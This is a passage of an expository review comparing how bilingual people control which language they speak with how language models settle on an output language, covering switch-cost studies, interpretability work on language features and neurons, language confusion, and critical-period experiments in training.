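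The model's best-known prediction is that returning to the dominant language should take longer than returning to the weaker one, because more active words are suppressed more. Suppose English is the speaker's dominant language, a picture of a cat gives "cat" an activity of 10 and "gato" an activity of 6, and suppression halves the competitor's activity. Saying "gato" then lowers the activity of "cat" by 5, while saying "cat" lowers the activity of "gato" by only 3. If some of the suppression lasts until the next picture, English words have more activity to regain than Spanish ones. The next picture usually shows something else, so the prediction also requires suppression to affect other words with the same language tag.

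Kroll and Stewart attributed slow translation into L2 to a weak link between words. Green's model offers another explanation, that the translator has to suppress the stronger L1. Chang and Chen (2023) measured pupil size, which increases with mental effort, in 14 trainee translators. In *Translation directionality and the Inhibitory Control Model*, they report that translating a short text from Chinese into English took more effort than translating in the other direction. But they acknowledge that the two directions may differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to suppression. Switching experiments test the model more directly.

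### Equal and unequal switch costs

In *Bilingual Language Switching in Naming*, Meuter and Allport (1999) asked bilinguals to name numerals in their first or second language, with the language changing unpredictably. People took longer when the language had just changed than when it stayed the same. This difference, called the switch cost, was larger for switches into the dominant first language. The result is surprising without Green's model, because one might expect it to be easier to return to the easier language.

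Albert Costa and Mikel Santesteban reported in 2004 that highly proficient Spanish-Catalan bilinguals had equal switch costs in both directions. Green's model can explain this result, since two equally strong languages need equal suppression, but the costs were also equal when these bilinguals switched between their dominant language and a much weaker third language. Costa and Santesteban concluded that highly proficient bilinguals can consider only the words of the intended language and do not need to suppress the others.

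However, proficiency does not fully explain when switch costs are equal in both directions. Other experiments found equal costs in learners with a clearly dominant first language, and a few found larger costs for the weaker language. *Assessing the Evidence for Asymmetrical Switch Costs and Reversed Language Dominance Effects* (Gade, Declerck and colleagues, 2021) therefore pooled average naming times for 239 experimental conditions from 73 studies. On average, switching into the dominant language slowed naming by about 66 milliseconds, and switching into the other language slowed it by about 53.

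Gade and colleagues estimated the difference at about 12 milliseconds. The 95% credible interval, the range that probably contains the true value, ran from 34 milliseconds in the direction Green's model predicts to 11 in the opposite direction. The evidence therefore neither establishes an asymmetry nor rules out a fairly large one. They found no clearer asymmetry when they accounted for proficiency, or when they kept only experiments that gave people little or no time to prepare for a switch. Most proficiency scores were self-ratings, so the analysis may have missed a real influence of proficiency.

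How much bilinguals have recently used each language may affect switching as much as their proficiency does. Timmer, Wolna and colleagues (2025, preprint), in *Language context flexibly modulates language control mechanisms*, tested 77 Polish-English bilinguals in two sessions, one requiring mostly Polish picture names and the other mostly English. In the mostly Polish session, switching into Polish, their L1, was harder than switching into English. The pattern reversed in the mostly English session, although the participants' proficiency was the same. Proportional suppression can explain the reversal if the language a person is currently using most becomes the stronger competitor, but then researchers can't predict the asymmetry from proficiency alone.

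Bilinguals can also show a switch cost when they speak only one language. In *Asymmetrical switch costs in bilingual language production induced by reading words*, French speakers read a word before naming each picture in French. They named pictures more slowly after an English word than after a French word. When they named all the pictures in English, the language of the preceding word made no difference. This is the usual asymmetry, but the participants never had to avoid saying a French word in order to say an English one. Reading the English word must have been enough to make French harder to produce, either by suppressing French or by activating English.

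### Slower in the stronger language

In experiments that mix languages, bilinguals are sometimes slower overall in their dominant language than in their weaker one, even when the language has not just changed. Researchers call this reversed language dominance. It could happen because speakers suppress the dominant language throughout a block of trials to make both languages equally available, and suppress it slightly too much.

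Gade and colleagues found no reliable reversal in their main analysis. In a later *Correction* (2021), they acknowledged that one had appeared in experiments with little preparation time, with an estimated delay of about 18 milliseconds in the dominant language.

Goldrick and Gollan (2023), in *Inhibitory control of the dominant language*, objected that most of the 73 studies did not test each language in a separate block. Without that baseline, nobody can tell whether mixing the languages reversed the usual order of naming speeds. They found errors in 10 of the 41 sets of results in Gade and colleagues' data file, then reanalysed the studies that had single-language blocks. The table gives their estimates of naming times.

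| | Dominant language | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| One language per block | 793 ms | 832 ms |
| Mixed languages | 911 ms | 886 ms |

Mixing languages slowed responses in the dominant language by 118 milliseconds and in the other by 54. The advantage of the dominant language shrank or reversed in 14 of the 16 conditions in which young adults named pictures on cue. Correcting the errors made little difference to the statistical result, but analysing raw response times instead of their logarithms did. Goldrick and Gollan used logarithms because a few very slow averages can distort an analysis of raw times. With raw times, the credible interval for the change included zero. Using logarithms is reasonable, but the evidence would be more secure if both analyses agreed.

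Other experiments suggest that this slowing depends on competition between words. In *Competition for selection drives the nature of bilingual language*, 48 English-dominant speakers of Spanish and English named pictures and read single words aloud. In both tasks, switching into English slowed responses more than switching into Spanish did, but English was slower than Spanish overall only in picture naming. A written word specifies which word to say, so its translation should compete less than it does in picture naming.

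Bilinguals who read a mixed-language paragraph aloud occasionally replace a word with its translation, for example saying "pero" when the text has "but". They do this more often when the written word is in their dominant language. Goldrick and Gollan increased the number of language switches in such paragraphs and had 48 English-dominant bilinguals read them aloud. The readers made 607 of these replacements, and they replaced English words more often even where the text had not just switched languages. Words of the dominant language therefore seem to be harder to produce throughout a mixed text, as they are throughout a mixed block of pictures.

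### After a block, and by choice

If suppression lasts, it should be detectable after the need for it has ended. In Timmer and colleagues' experiment, participants named pictures faster in Polish than in English before the switching task. During the task Polish became the slower language, and it remained slower in the single-language blocks that followed. In several other experiments, naming pictures in one language for a whole block made people worse at naming them in the other language in the next block. This can distort measurements of language dominance, because a person tested in L1 straight after L2 may appear weaker in L1 than usual.

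Outside the laboratory, bilinguals often choose when to switch languages. In 2009 Tamar Gollan and Victor Ferreira let Spanish-English bilinguals name pictures in whichever language came to mind. Many switched without being asked. Switching still took time, but switching into the dominant language took no longer than switching into the other. Overall, though, the participants named pictures more slowly in the dominant language. People who can choose may use their weaker language mainly for words they know well, which would make that language look fast even if they weren't suppressing the dominant one. Free choice also makes the equal delays weak evidence against Green's model, because speakers who say whichever word comes to mind first have less reason to suppress either language.

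### Suppression or extra activation

A speaker could also control two languages without suppressing either. *What about proactive language control?* describes a proposal by Wido La Heij in which words of the intended language receive extra activation. With the activities from the earlier example, a Spanish-English speaker who wants to say "gato" could raise its activity from 6 to 12, above the 10 of "cat". To say "cat", the speaker needs little or no extra activation. If the extra activation fades slowly, Spanish words will still compete strongly when the speaker returns to English, while English words will be hardly stronger than usual when the speaker returns to Spanish. Returning to English would therefore take longer than returning to Spanish, as it would with suppression.

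Unequal switch costs therefore don't show which of the two views is right. Slower responses in the dominant language after a mixed block don't either, because the dominant language could still be suppressed or the weaker one could still have extra activation.

Costa and Santesteban's proposal is also hard to separate from suppression if it works through a threshold, the level of activity a word must reach before a speaker can say it. As Goldrick and Gollan point out, raising the threshold for all English words by 2 has the same effect as lowering their activity by 2, so experiments can't distinguish the two.

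Reversed dominance in mixed blocks somewhat favours suppression over extra activation. Goldrick and Gollan ask why speakers who can make their weaker language more active than their dominant one don't also do so when they use the weaker language alone, where they are usually slower. They accept that it is logically possible that speakers do this only when both languages are in use, but see no independent reason for it.

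Better evidence comes from people who switch among three languages. Compare a speaker's last response in these two sequences:

- German, Turkish, German
- English, Turkish, German

Both sequences end with a switch from Turkish to German, but in the German-Turkish-German sequence, the speaker has only just stopped using German. If switching to Turkish required suppressing German, some of that suppression should remain and slow the last response. If the speaker had instead given German extra activation at the start, the remaining activation should speed up the last response. Several experiments have found that people respond more slowly when they return to the language they used two items earlier. This is the clearest evidence that speakers suppress a language, because lingering activation predicts the opposite, but it does not show that they suppress stronger languages more.

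Some of the evidence that suppression depends on a language's strength comes from a study of 286 Spanish-English bilinguals, *Which bilinguals reverse language dominance and why?* (Declerck, Kleinman and Gollan, 2020). The dominant language lost more of its advantage in mixed blocks when the two languages were further apart in proficiency, as measured by a separate picture-naming test. Green's model predicts this, but so does the explanation that the weaker language receives extra activation, because a weaker language would need more of it to compete.

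### Brain damage and imaging

Brain damage can impair bilingual people's control over which language they use while leaving the languages themselves largely intact. In 2000, Franco Fabbro and colleagues described a man who spoke Friulian and Italian and had damage to the left frontal lobe and the anterior cingulate, a region near the brain's midline. He kept switching languages when he should have used only one, but had no other language impairment. In 2014, Angela de Bruin and colleagues scanned speakers of three languages and found that switching involved regions that people also use to inhibit responses in nonverbal tasks.

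These findings suggest that control depends partly on systems outside the mental lexicon, as Green proposed. They don't show how those systems affect the words, since a region that is active during a switch could be suppressing one language or activating the other. A general decline in control also doesn't always have the expected effect. Goldrick and Gollan note that older bilinguals don't show reversed dominance when naming pictures, which could mean that they suppress less or avoid suppressing too much. But when reading mixed-language paragraphs aloud, older bilinguals, and even bilinguals with Alzheimer's disease, still replace more words from their dominant language than from their other language.

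### Three marks of inhibition

A researcher looking for inhibition in another system could test for three effects. The most basic is suppression of the competitor. When the system has to produce "gato", "cat" should be less active than when no particular language is required. Finding that "cat" is less active than "gato" would not be enough to show suppression, because extra activation of "gato" would produce the same difference.

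Suppression should also be proportional to the competitor's strength. If "cat" is normally twice as active as "gato", an instruction to use Spanish should reduce the activity of "cat" more than an instruction to use English reduces the activity of "gato". Testing this requires measuring the activity of both words before and after the language instruction.

Finally, once the system may use English again, "cat" should be harder to produce than if the system had never had to avoid it. As in the experiments with three languages, the comparison should keep the latest switch the same and change only what came before it, so that lingering suppression and lingering activation predict opposite results.

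## How language models settle on an output language

After a model has computed the opposite of "small", it still has to produce the word in a particular language, such as English "large", French "grand" or Chinese "大". In the patching experiments, patching in a latent from the middle layers could change the language of an answer without changing its meaning, so a model must represent the output language at least partly separately from the concept. Researchers have looked for the features, neurons and directions that represent the output language.

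### Language cues in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In Haiku's antonym prompts, some of the early features that track the language respond to an opening quotation mark, and others to the start of a document in a particular language. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for one language with those for another, Haiku still gave the opposite of "small", but in the new language.

The edit is a little like changing the coloured frame that shows a bilingual person which language to use for the next picture. However, every prompt required an answer in the same language as the prompt, so the experiment can't show whether these features track the language of the text or the language of the answer. The two differ when, for example, an English prompt requires a French answer.

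#### Double inhibition

In Haiku, shared features affect English output more directly than output in other languages. The shared features for "large" have strong direct effects on the English words "large" and "big". French "grand" and Chinese "大" depend more on additional features that promote a meaning in one language.

The English cues have a weak and mixed direct effect on "large". They seem to work mainly by suppressing features that suppress English. For example, one English-quote feature has its strongest negative connection to a feature that promotes "large" in Romance languages such as French and suppresses it in other languages, especially English.

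Suppose the shared features give "large" a score of 5 and "grand" a score of 3. The Romance feature has an activity of 2, and each unit adds 2 to "grand" and subtracts 1 from "large", which brings "grand" to 7 and "large" to 3. An English-quote feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of −0.5 then contributes −2 to the Romance feature. This reduces the Romance feature to zero, so the scores return to 5 for "large" and 3 for "grand".

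| Active features | "large" | "grand" |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features only | 5 | 3 |
| Shared and Romance features | 3 | 7 |
| Shared and Romance features, with the English cue | 5 | 3 |

The English cue raises "large" by 2 indirectly, by removing something that was suppressing it. "Large" is also the output when there is no cue, as long as nothing activates the Romance feature. English is the default in the sense that it only requires this feature to be inactive, whereas French has to be promoted by it.

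This account rests on a few features and one pair of opposites. The connections also belong to the transcoder, which only approximates the model.

### Late features that carry the language

Harrasse and colleagues also found early features that indicated the output language after a quotation mark, but not consistently in other kinds of text. In the models' last layers, however, every attribution graph contained a small group of features that promoted words of the required language. These features were active on most tokens in their language but mostly inactive at the beginning of a text, where a few letters may not be enough to distinguish English, French and German.

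These late features get their information about the language from early features and from the tokens, through connections whose effects add up. To test whether the late features control the output, the researchers set those of one language to zero and added those of another, using the activities from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose substantially in the model's ranking, but to make it the top prediction, they usually had to change further features or try several strengths. Their conclusion that such edits "reliably shift" the output language is therefore a little too strong.

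When the researchers trained a model on more Arabic, Chinese or German, its features changed most in the same late layers. The features that changed most there increasingly favoured words of that language.

Dominant languages had fewer of these frequently active features than other languages. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that a default language needs less explicit support, which is consistent with the direct route to English in Haiku.

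### Language-specific neurons

Other researchers look for single neurons that respond mainly to one language. A common method, Language Activation Probability Entropy (LAPE), scores each neuron by how evenly its activity is spread across languages, using the same kind of entropy that Harrasse and colleagues used for features. A low score means the neuron is active mainly in one or a few languages. Researchers exclude neurons that are rarely active in any language, then select those with the lowest scores.

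In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied this method to four models and 21 languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, most of the language-specific neurons were in layers 17 to 28. Related languages shared many of them. The most specific 1% of neurons included 1,492 for Tibetan, 681 for Chinese, 269 for French and 61 for English.

The small number of neurons for English again suggests that English is a default that needs little dedicated machinery, but it could also be an artifact of the method. Web pages in many languages contain English names and phrases. A neuron for English would respond to these too, so it would score as less specific to English than it is.

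The researchers then tried to force the model to answer in a chosen language. They asked six simple questions, such as "How are you today?", in each of the 21 languages, with no instruction about the language of the answer. In one condition, they activated the target language's neurons. In the other, they also switched off the question language's neurons. The table gives the percentage of answers in the target language when the researchers used the most specific 5% of neurons. In DiffMean, the last method, the adjustment is the difference between average activity in the target language and average activity in the others.

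| Method | Target language activated | Question's language also switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the target language's average activity | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| Replacing activity with that average | 32.8% | 42.8% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |

Switching off the neurons for the question's language improved results by 10 to 14 points with every method, so activity in one language competes with the production of another. When the German neurons were switched off and the Japanese ones activated, the model answered the German question "Wie geht es dir heute?" in Japanese. It was harder to force the model to answer in languages that probably had little training text.

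Gurgurov and colleagues also switched off the neurons of widely used languages one after another while the model answered English questions. Without its English neurons, the model sometimes answered in Spanish, French or Russian. Without its English and French neurons, the answers that changed were mostly in Russian. The model therefore seems to fall back on other languages when its first choice is weakened. Some answers stayed in English throughout, which the researchers attribute to a strong preference for English. If English depends on so few dedicated neurons, removing them may also have left most of what the model uses to produce English intact.

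### Steering along a language direction

One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so *LangFIR* (2026) controls language with sparse features instead, and identifies the features for a language without translated texts. A simpler alternative is to add a steering vector to the whole latent. Researchers calculate this vector, or language direction, by subtracting the average latent for text in the source language from the average for text in the target language. Adding it pushes the latent towards the target language and away from the source language at the same time, so its success cannot show which matters more.

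*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compared such methods on 70 questions in 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answers were in the target language with how relevant they were, and is low if either is low. The table shows results for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B. "Instruction" in the table means an English request such as "Respond in German".

| Target language | Language direction | Language neurons | Instruction |
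|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 97.0 | 95.5 | 57.4 |
| Swahili | 49.8 | 52.7 | 83.8 |
| Georgian | 32.9 | 27.4 | 80.3 |
| Maltese | 15.6 | 20.8 | 68.7 |
| Tibetan | 8.5 | 7.6 | 33.5 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.5 | 80.1 | 67.7 |

The average for instructions includes an English score of 7.1, which is so low for a model trained mostly on English that it may reflect a fault in the test. Without English, the average would still be only about 70.

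A steering method can fail in a language the model can write, as with Georgian, Maltese and Swahili. The average latent for such a language may capture its script and word fragments better than it captures whatever the later layers use to choose words.

Language directions did better than neurons in *CLaS-Bench*, whereas Gurgurov and colleagues found the reverse. The two comparisons used different questions and different versions of the model. Gurgurov and colleagues seem to have applied DiffMean only to their selected neurons, while *CLaS-Bench* applied it to the whole latent. Steering in *CLaS-Bench* worked at low strength in early layers but needed more in later ones, perhaps because a small early change has more layers to build up through.

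### When the wrong language comes out

In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "language confusion" for a model's failure to write in the required language. A model given an Arabic prompt may answer entirely in English, write some lines in English or insert single foreign words. In their tests, even the strongest models sometimes used the wrong language when a prompt in one language asked for an answer in another.

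In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) used the resulting benchmark to test Llama-3-8B in 15 languages, with the prompt and the expected answer in the same language. The share of answers with every line in the right language was 99.5% for English, 73% for Spanish, 14% for Japanese and 8% for Hindi. The average was 36.5%. A version with additional training on multilingual conversations averaged 96.8%, and the newer Llama-3.1-8B was also nearly perfect. The original model therefore mostly had trouble choosing the language, which fairly modest training could correct.

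To find where the choice of language goes wrong, Nie and colleagues applied the tuned lens just before the first token in the wrong language. English tokens led in the early and middle layers whether or not the model went on to switch to English. The right language overtook English in the last few layers when the model stayed in that language, but English remained ahead when the model switched. Part of this result only restates the error, because the final layers have to favour English if the next token is English. But it also suggests that the model fails at a late step, after a middle stage that looks much the same in successful answers.

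The researchers then looked for late neurons that raised the probability of the wrong token. They chose the 100 whose contribution had fallen most in the version with multilingual training, and set them to zero in the original model. Across 14 languages other than English, the share of lines in the right language rose from 36% to 78%. Portuguese reached 97%, but Korean only 40%. Accuracy fell slightly, from 46.4% to 44.9%, on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Removing neurons chosen by how often they had seemed important had no effect on language confusion, so it isn't enough to remove any late neurons that are active.

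When a model switches to the wrong language, words of the right language are usually still available. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) ran Qwen3-8B on texts that tend to cause such confusion and examined the points where a token of the wrong language was among the candidates for the next token. A wrong-language token ranked first 57% of the time, but a token of the right language was among the top three 99% of the time. Similarly, a bilingual person naming a cat has both "cat" and "gato" active. The paper proposes blocking tokens of unwanted languages before the next token is selected. This would control the language model's choice from outside, whereas Green's model places that kind of control inside the speaker.

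### Mixed languages in written reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be in a different language from the question. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) examined s1, a model whose developers taught it to reason from English examples. For questions in four other languages, at least 92.5% of its reasoning sentences were entirely in English. In most of the rest, s1 quoted a phrase from the question and then discussed it in English. A bilingual student might also mix languages in this orderly way.

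Other models switch languages more freely. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) traced English-Chinese mixing mainly to reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Models mixed more on harder questions, and on a set of mathematics problems they were more accurate when free to mix than when restricted to one language. The paper concludes that mixing is a deliberate strategy. A simpler explanation is that the restriction lowers accuracy, since it sometimes forces a model to output a less suitable token than it otherwise would. But the researchers also trained a classifier to predict which switches would help, and using it improved results over reasoning in one language, which suggests that at least some switches are useful.

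Evidence is mixed on whether mixing languages helps models reason. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the developers of DeepSeek-R1 saw performance drop when they added a reward for keeping to one language, while another team found that unmixed answers were more accurate on logic problems. The paper also reports that the languages in the written reasoning match those the model favours internally. Mixing could therefore have the same cause as language confusion, although a reward for correct answers does not discourage mixing.

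### Comparing this with inhibitory control

In Green's model, a speaker suppresses words of the unwanted language. In a language model, extra activation of one language can look like suppression of the other, because probabilities have to add up to one. Suppose "flower" has a score of 2.5 and "花" a score of 1.5, and no other token matters. "Flower" then has a probability of 73%. If a Chinese cue raises the score of "花" to 4.5, the probability of "flower" falls to 12%, although its own score hasn't changed.

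Evidence of suppression therefore has to come from scores or features, and there is some from Haiku. The Romance feature lowers the score of English "large", and the English cue lowers the activity of the Romance feature. But to show that English falls below its normal level when Haiku has to answer in French, researchers would also need a prompt that calls for no particular language. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline of this kind, suppressing the source language's neurons by setting them to a language-neutral average instead of zero. But it does this to steer models, not to measure whether they suppress a language themselves. Gurgurov and colleagues' results have the same limit, because the researchers did the suppressing when they switched off the question's language.

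The suppression Green describes is also a reaction to the competitor's activity and proportional to it, whereas training fixes a negative weight. In the invented example, the Romance feature takes 2 points from "large" whether "large" has a score of 5 or 10. The weight may still reflect how strong a language usually is. The actual Romance feature in Haiku counts against English more than against other languages, as one would expect if training had produced the strongest suppression of the most frequent competitor.

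A model could also suppress words reactively within a single prediction. A feature in a late layer might respond when a Chinese cue is present and "flower" is active in the middle layers, and then lower the score of "flower". To test this, a researcher could strengthen "flower" in a middle layer during a Chinese task and measure whether later layers lower its score more. None of the experiments on language cues, neurons or steering included this test.

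### What could leave an after-effect

In people, suppression can outlast the word that caused it, which is why returning to a recently abandoned language takes longer. A model's parameters don't change while it writes, and the latent for each new token starts from that token's input vector, so suppressing a feature at one position doesn't by itself weaken it at the next. Earlier processing can affect later words only through the text already written and attention to the latents at earlier positions. Those latents might include a record that English was unwanted, which could have a lasting effect.

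The after-effects researchers have observed are in the opposite direction. Nie and colleagues replaced only the first wrong-language token in each of Llama-3-8B's confused answers with the token that the multilingual version of the model had produced, then let Llama-3-8B continue. The share of answers entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%. A token in one language evidently makes more tokens in that language likely. This resembles the lingering activation that some psychologists propose as an alternative to suppression.

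A few words at the start can also keep a model's written reasoning in one language for a long passage. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, Xu and Zhang (2026) set the language of a model's reasoning by starting it with a translation of "Okay, the user is asking". The average latents for different reasoning languages occupied separate regions at every layer they show for Qwen3-8B, including the middle ones.

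Xu and Zhang then made the models return to English for the answer, again with a short prefix. Another model rated the quality of Qwen3-8B's answers, which averaged 96.8 out of 100 after English reasoning and 95.8 after reasoning in the other languages. This difference doesn't measure how hard it is to switch, because the reasoning itself may have been slightly worse in those languages and the prefix had already supplied the first English words.

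No published study appears to have measured a switch cost in a language model. The effect would have to appear as a lower probability for the right word or as more errors. It couldn't be the usual delay, because a model normally does about the same amount of computation for a token whether or not the language has just changed.

The closest studies use language models to examine how people switch languages. Sterner and Teufel (2025), in *Minimal Pair-Based Evaluation of Code-Switching*, collected up to 1,000 naturally mixed sentences for each of 11 language pairs and made a slightly altered version of each. Bilinguals preferred the natural sentences, and larger models more consistently gave them a higher probability than the altered ones. This shows that models learn where people tend to switch, but it doesn't show whether switching makes the next word harder to produce. *Code-switching in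 text and speech challenges information-theoretic speaker design* (2024) used a Chinese language model to estimate how predictable words were, and found that writers tend to switch languages where the next word is hard to predict. In that study, the difficulty comes from the place in the sentence and is present before the switch.

The experiments with speakers of three languages suggest a better test. A model could name the same series of described objects in the order German, Turkish, German or English, Turkish, German, with a cue for each language. Lasting suppression would make the final German word less probable in the first order than in the second. The effect of a single token on Llama-3-8B suggests that the word would instead be more probable, since German would already be in the text.

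## Order and amount of exposure in people and in training data

Llama-3-8B often slips into English when it should write in another language, and the usual explanation is that it was trained on far more English than any other language. Bilingual people also have a language that comes more easily to them, possibly because they learned it first, started it at a younger age, or have heard and spoken it more over their lives. These reasons often coincide, but they can also occur separately. The table compares two invented 40-year-olds with a model.

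| | Grew up in Greece, moved to Australia at 25 | Grew up in Australia with Greek-speaking parents | Model trained on a shuffled mix, 90% English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language met first | Greek | Greek | none |
| Start of English | age 10, at school | age 4, at nursery school | first training step |
| Amount of English so far | less than Greek | more than Greek | nine times all other languages together |
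| Stronger language now | probably Greek | probably English | English |

Greek is both people's first language, but only one of them is likely to be dominant in it. The model has a dominant language but no first language.

### Age and second-language grammar

In 1989 Jacqueline Johnson and Elissa Newport asked 46 native speakers of Korean and Chinese to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. All of them had moved to the United States, and those who had arrived at a later age did worse. Many researchers explain such results by a critical period, a stage of life after which people become less able to learn a language. But people who start later have usually also had less practice. For anyone who keeps using the language,

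$$\text{years of exposure} = \text{current age} - \text{age at first exposure}$$

so nobody can change one of these without changing another. Of two 30-year-olds, one who began English at 5 has had 25 years of it, and one who began at 20 has had 10. A researcher could wait and test the later learner at 45, but then the two would differ in age.

In *A critical period for second language acquisition* (2018), Hartshorne, Tenenbaum and Pinker used a computational model to separate the three quantities. Their data came from nearly 670,000 people who took their grammar quiz, which MIT describes as by far the largest dataset for a study of language-learning ability. The researchers estimated that the ability to learn grammar drops at age 17.4. This estimate is about how fast people learn, not the level they reach. Someone who starts at 15 has only a couple of years at the faster rate and may never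 catch up with someone who started at 5.

Chen and Hartshorne (2021) acknowledge a need for caution because the data and the analysis are new. The cause of the drop is also unknown. Tenenbaum told MIT News that it could be biological, or it could be social or cultural, since many people leave home around 18 and start full-time work or specialised study.

A critical period requires the decline in language learning to begin or change at a particular age, so a gradual decline with age would not be evidence of one. Researchers disagree widely about that age. *The Critical Period Hypothesis in Second Language Acquisition* lists proposals from 12 to 18 years, and some as early as 12 months for the sounds of a language. *The Bilingual Native Speaker Competence* cites a proposal of three and a half years. Brain recordings had not settled the question by 2015, when *Age Effects in L2 Grammar Processing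 as Revealed by ERPs* noted that earlier experiments differed too much in their languages and in their learners' ages and proficiency.

The number of late learners who reach a native level also depends on which native speakers they are compared with. *Is Adult Second Language Acquisition Defective?* gives the scores of two groups of native English speakers on the same grammar test. One group averaged 15.9 years of education and scored between 83 and 100. The other, which was closer to the British population, averaged 13.7 years and scored between 73 and 100. A late learner who scored 80 would fall below the first group's range but within the second's.

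The age at which people start learning a language may matter most for their first language. Cormier, Schembri and colleagues (2012), in *First language acquisition differs from second language acquisition in prelingually deaf signers*, tested deaf people who had learned British Sign Language at different ages. Later learners judged its grammar less accurately, but only among those who had started by about age 8. Those who started after 8 seemed to have English as their first language and may have used it to help them learn to sign. A late start may therefore do less harm to people who already know another language.

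### When a first language weakens

Birdsong's examples of adoptees and people who speak a minority language at home, known as heritage speakers, show that an L2 can become dominant. Heritage speakers may still use their home language every day, but it often falls behind the majority language once they start school in that language.

A child who loses all contact with their first language can lose much more of it. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues, 2024) cites research on Korean-born people adopted in France who no longer recognised Korean, although some had lived in Korea for up to eight years. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (Koga, Kando and Miyao, 2025) reports that the adoptees did poorly at recognising Korean words, sentences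 and speech sounds.

Adults who emigrate rarely forget their first language entirely. This suggests that being older at emigration protects the language, but adults also tend to keep more contact with it than children do. They can phone relatives, read news from home or think in the language.

Even the adoptees may not have lost their first language completely. In 2014, Lara Pierce and colleagues scanned girls whom French-speaking families had adopted from China. The girls no longer knew any Chinese, but their brains responded to its tones much as Chinese speakers' brains did.

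In 2010, Jonathan Grainger, Katherine Midgley and Phillip Holcomb proposed BIA-d, a developmental version of the Bilingual Interactive Activation model, for people who start an L2 late, usually in a classroom. It describes how exposure could gradually change the links between words and concepts. For an English speaker learning French, "fleur" at first activates its translation "flower" and reaches the concept through it, as in the Revised Hierarchical Model. Because "fleur" and the concept are then active at the same time, a direct link between them strengthens. The learner comes to depend less on the translation, and the link between the two words weakens. "Fleur" eventually competes with English words in a single lexicon, as in BIA+. The language node for French also becomes better at suppressing English words, a role that language nodes had largely lost in BIA+.

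BIA-d thus resembles the Revised Hierarchical Model early in learning and its rival later on. This change depends on how often the learner encounters French words, so the model does not need to assume a biological age limit.

### Training models on a schedule

To separate the effects of order, age and amount in people, researchers would have to randomly assign children to start a second language at age 3, 10 or 20, control how much they heard of each language, and follow them for decades. This would be unethical and impractical. Families choose where to live and which languages to speak, and these choices are tied to schooling, income and motivation. Researchers can match people on some of these factors. For example, *Beyond age* compares heritage speakers of Greek with late learners of English, matches them strictly for age and education, and tests them in both languages. But the groups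 could still differ in unmeasured ways.

A researcher can keep a model's design and training text the same and change only when the second language begins. Constantinescu and colleagues did this to test for a critical period. They trained GPT-2 and RoBERTa models, each with about 130 million parameters, on 600 million tokens of English and the same amount of German or Finnish, going through the text six times. Some models learned both languages from the start, like children in a bilingual home. Others learned one language and then only the other, like emigrants who never hear their first language again. A third group learned one language and then continued with both, like most late learners.

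Models that learned English after German or Finnish did as well in English as models that learned both languages together, or slightly better, whereas a critical period should have made them worse. Models trained only on English did best, but they were also trained on twice as much English, which may explain their advantage. A late start did no harm even when models went through the text 48 times instead of six, which delayed the second language much longer.

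Koga and colleagues found much the same with speech. They trained HuBERT, a model that learns from audio, on recordings of adults talking to young children in English, Japanese or French. They saved copies at ten points in the first language's training, from 5,000 to 120,000 steps, and then trained each copy for the same amount on a second language. When English came second, the copies that switched latest were generally as good as the others at telling English speech sounds apart, or better, whereas a critical period should have made them the worst. However, none of the copies matched a model trained only on English.

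#### Making a model less able to change

Constantinescu and colleagues could produce something like a critical period by reducing the model's plasticity, or capacity to change. They used elastic weight consolidation, a method that adds a penalty to the error $\mathcal{L}_{L2}$ that the model is trained to reduce in its second language. In the form that later researchers took from their code, the total is

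$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{L2}(\theta) + \lambda \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a parameter, $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of training on the first language, and $F_i$ estimates how important it is for that language. The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, moving a parameter by 0.1 costs 0.1 if its importance is 10, but only 0.001 if its importance is 0.1. The model is therefore freest to change the parameters that the first language needs least.

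With this penalty, models kept more of their first language and learned the second less well, as late learners do. A strong penalty preserved the first language but almost prevented the model from learning the second, while a weak one did the reverse. The researchers chose the strength at which the model did about equally well in both languages, so that balance is not a prediction about people.

The results refute the claim that successful statistical learning always leads to a critical period. As Constantinescu and colleagues acknowledge, they are only weak evidence that biology causes the critical period in people. Earlier researchers had found that networks lost plasticity through learning alone, but those networks were tiny by today's standards, so the newer models may have stayed plastic because they had spare capacity. The penalty doesn't favour biology or learning as the explanation,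 because it combines features of both. The experimenters decide when it starts, as a biological clock might, but the importance of each parameter depends on what the model has already learned.

In a preliminary follow-up, *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training*, Benymon, Whipps and Ghobadi (2026) examined the penalty's effects inside a model. They trained a two-layer model on 2,490 English sentences and then on the same number in German or Finnish. The penalty reduced the change in parameters important for English by about 6%, but the average similarity between the two layers' states and those of the original English model changed by less than 0.001. The penalty may have been too weak for such a small model. The researchers ran each condition only once and always introduced the second language at the same point, so, as they point out, the experiment does not test for a critical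 period.

### Sudden and gradual forgetting

Models can lose an earlier language much more abruptly than people do. When Constantinescu and colleagues switched their English-first models to German or Finnish alone, the models quickly became worse at English and had lost almost all of it by the end of training. Machine-learning researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Eight times as much training on the first language did not prevent it. Models that continued training on English alongside the second language kept what they had learned.

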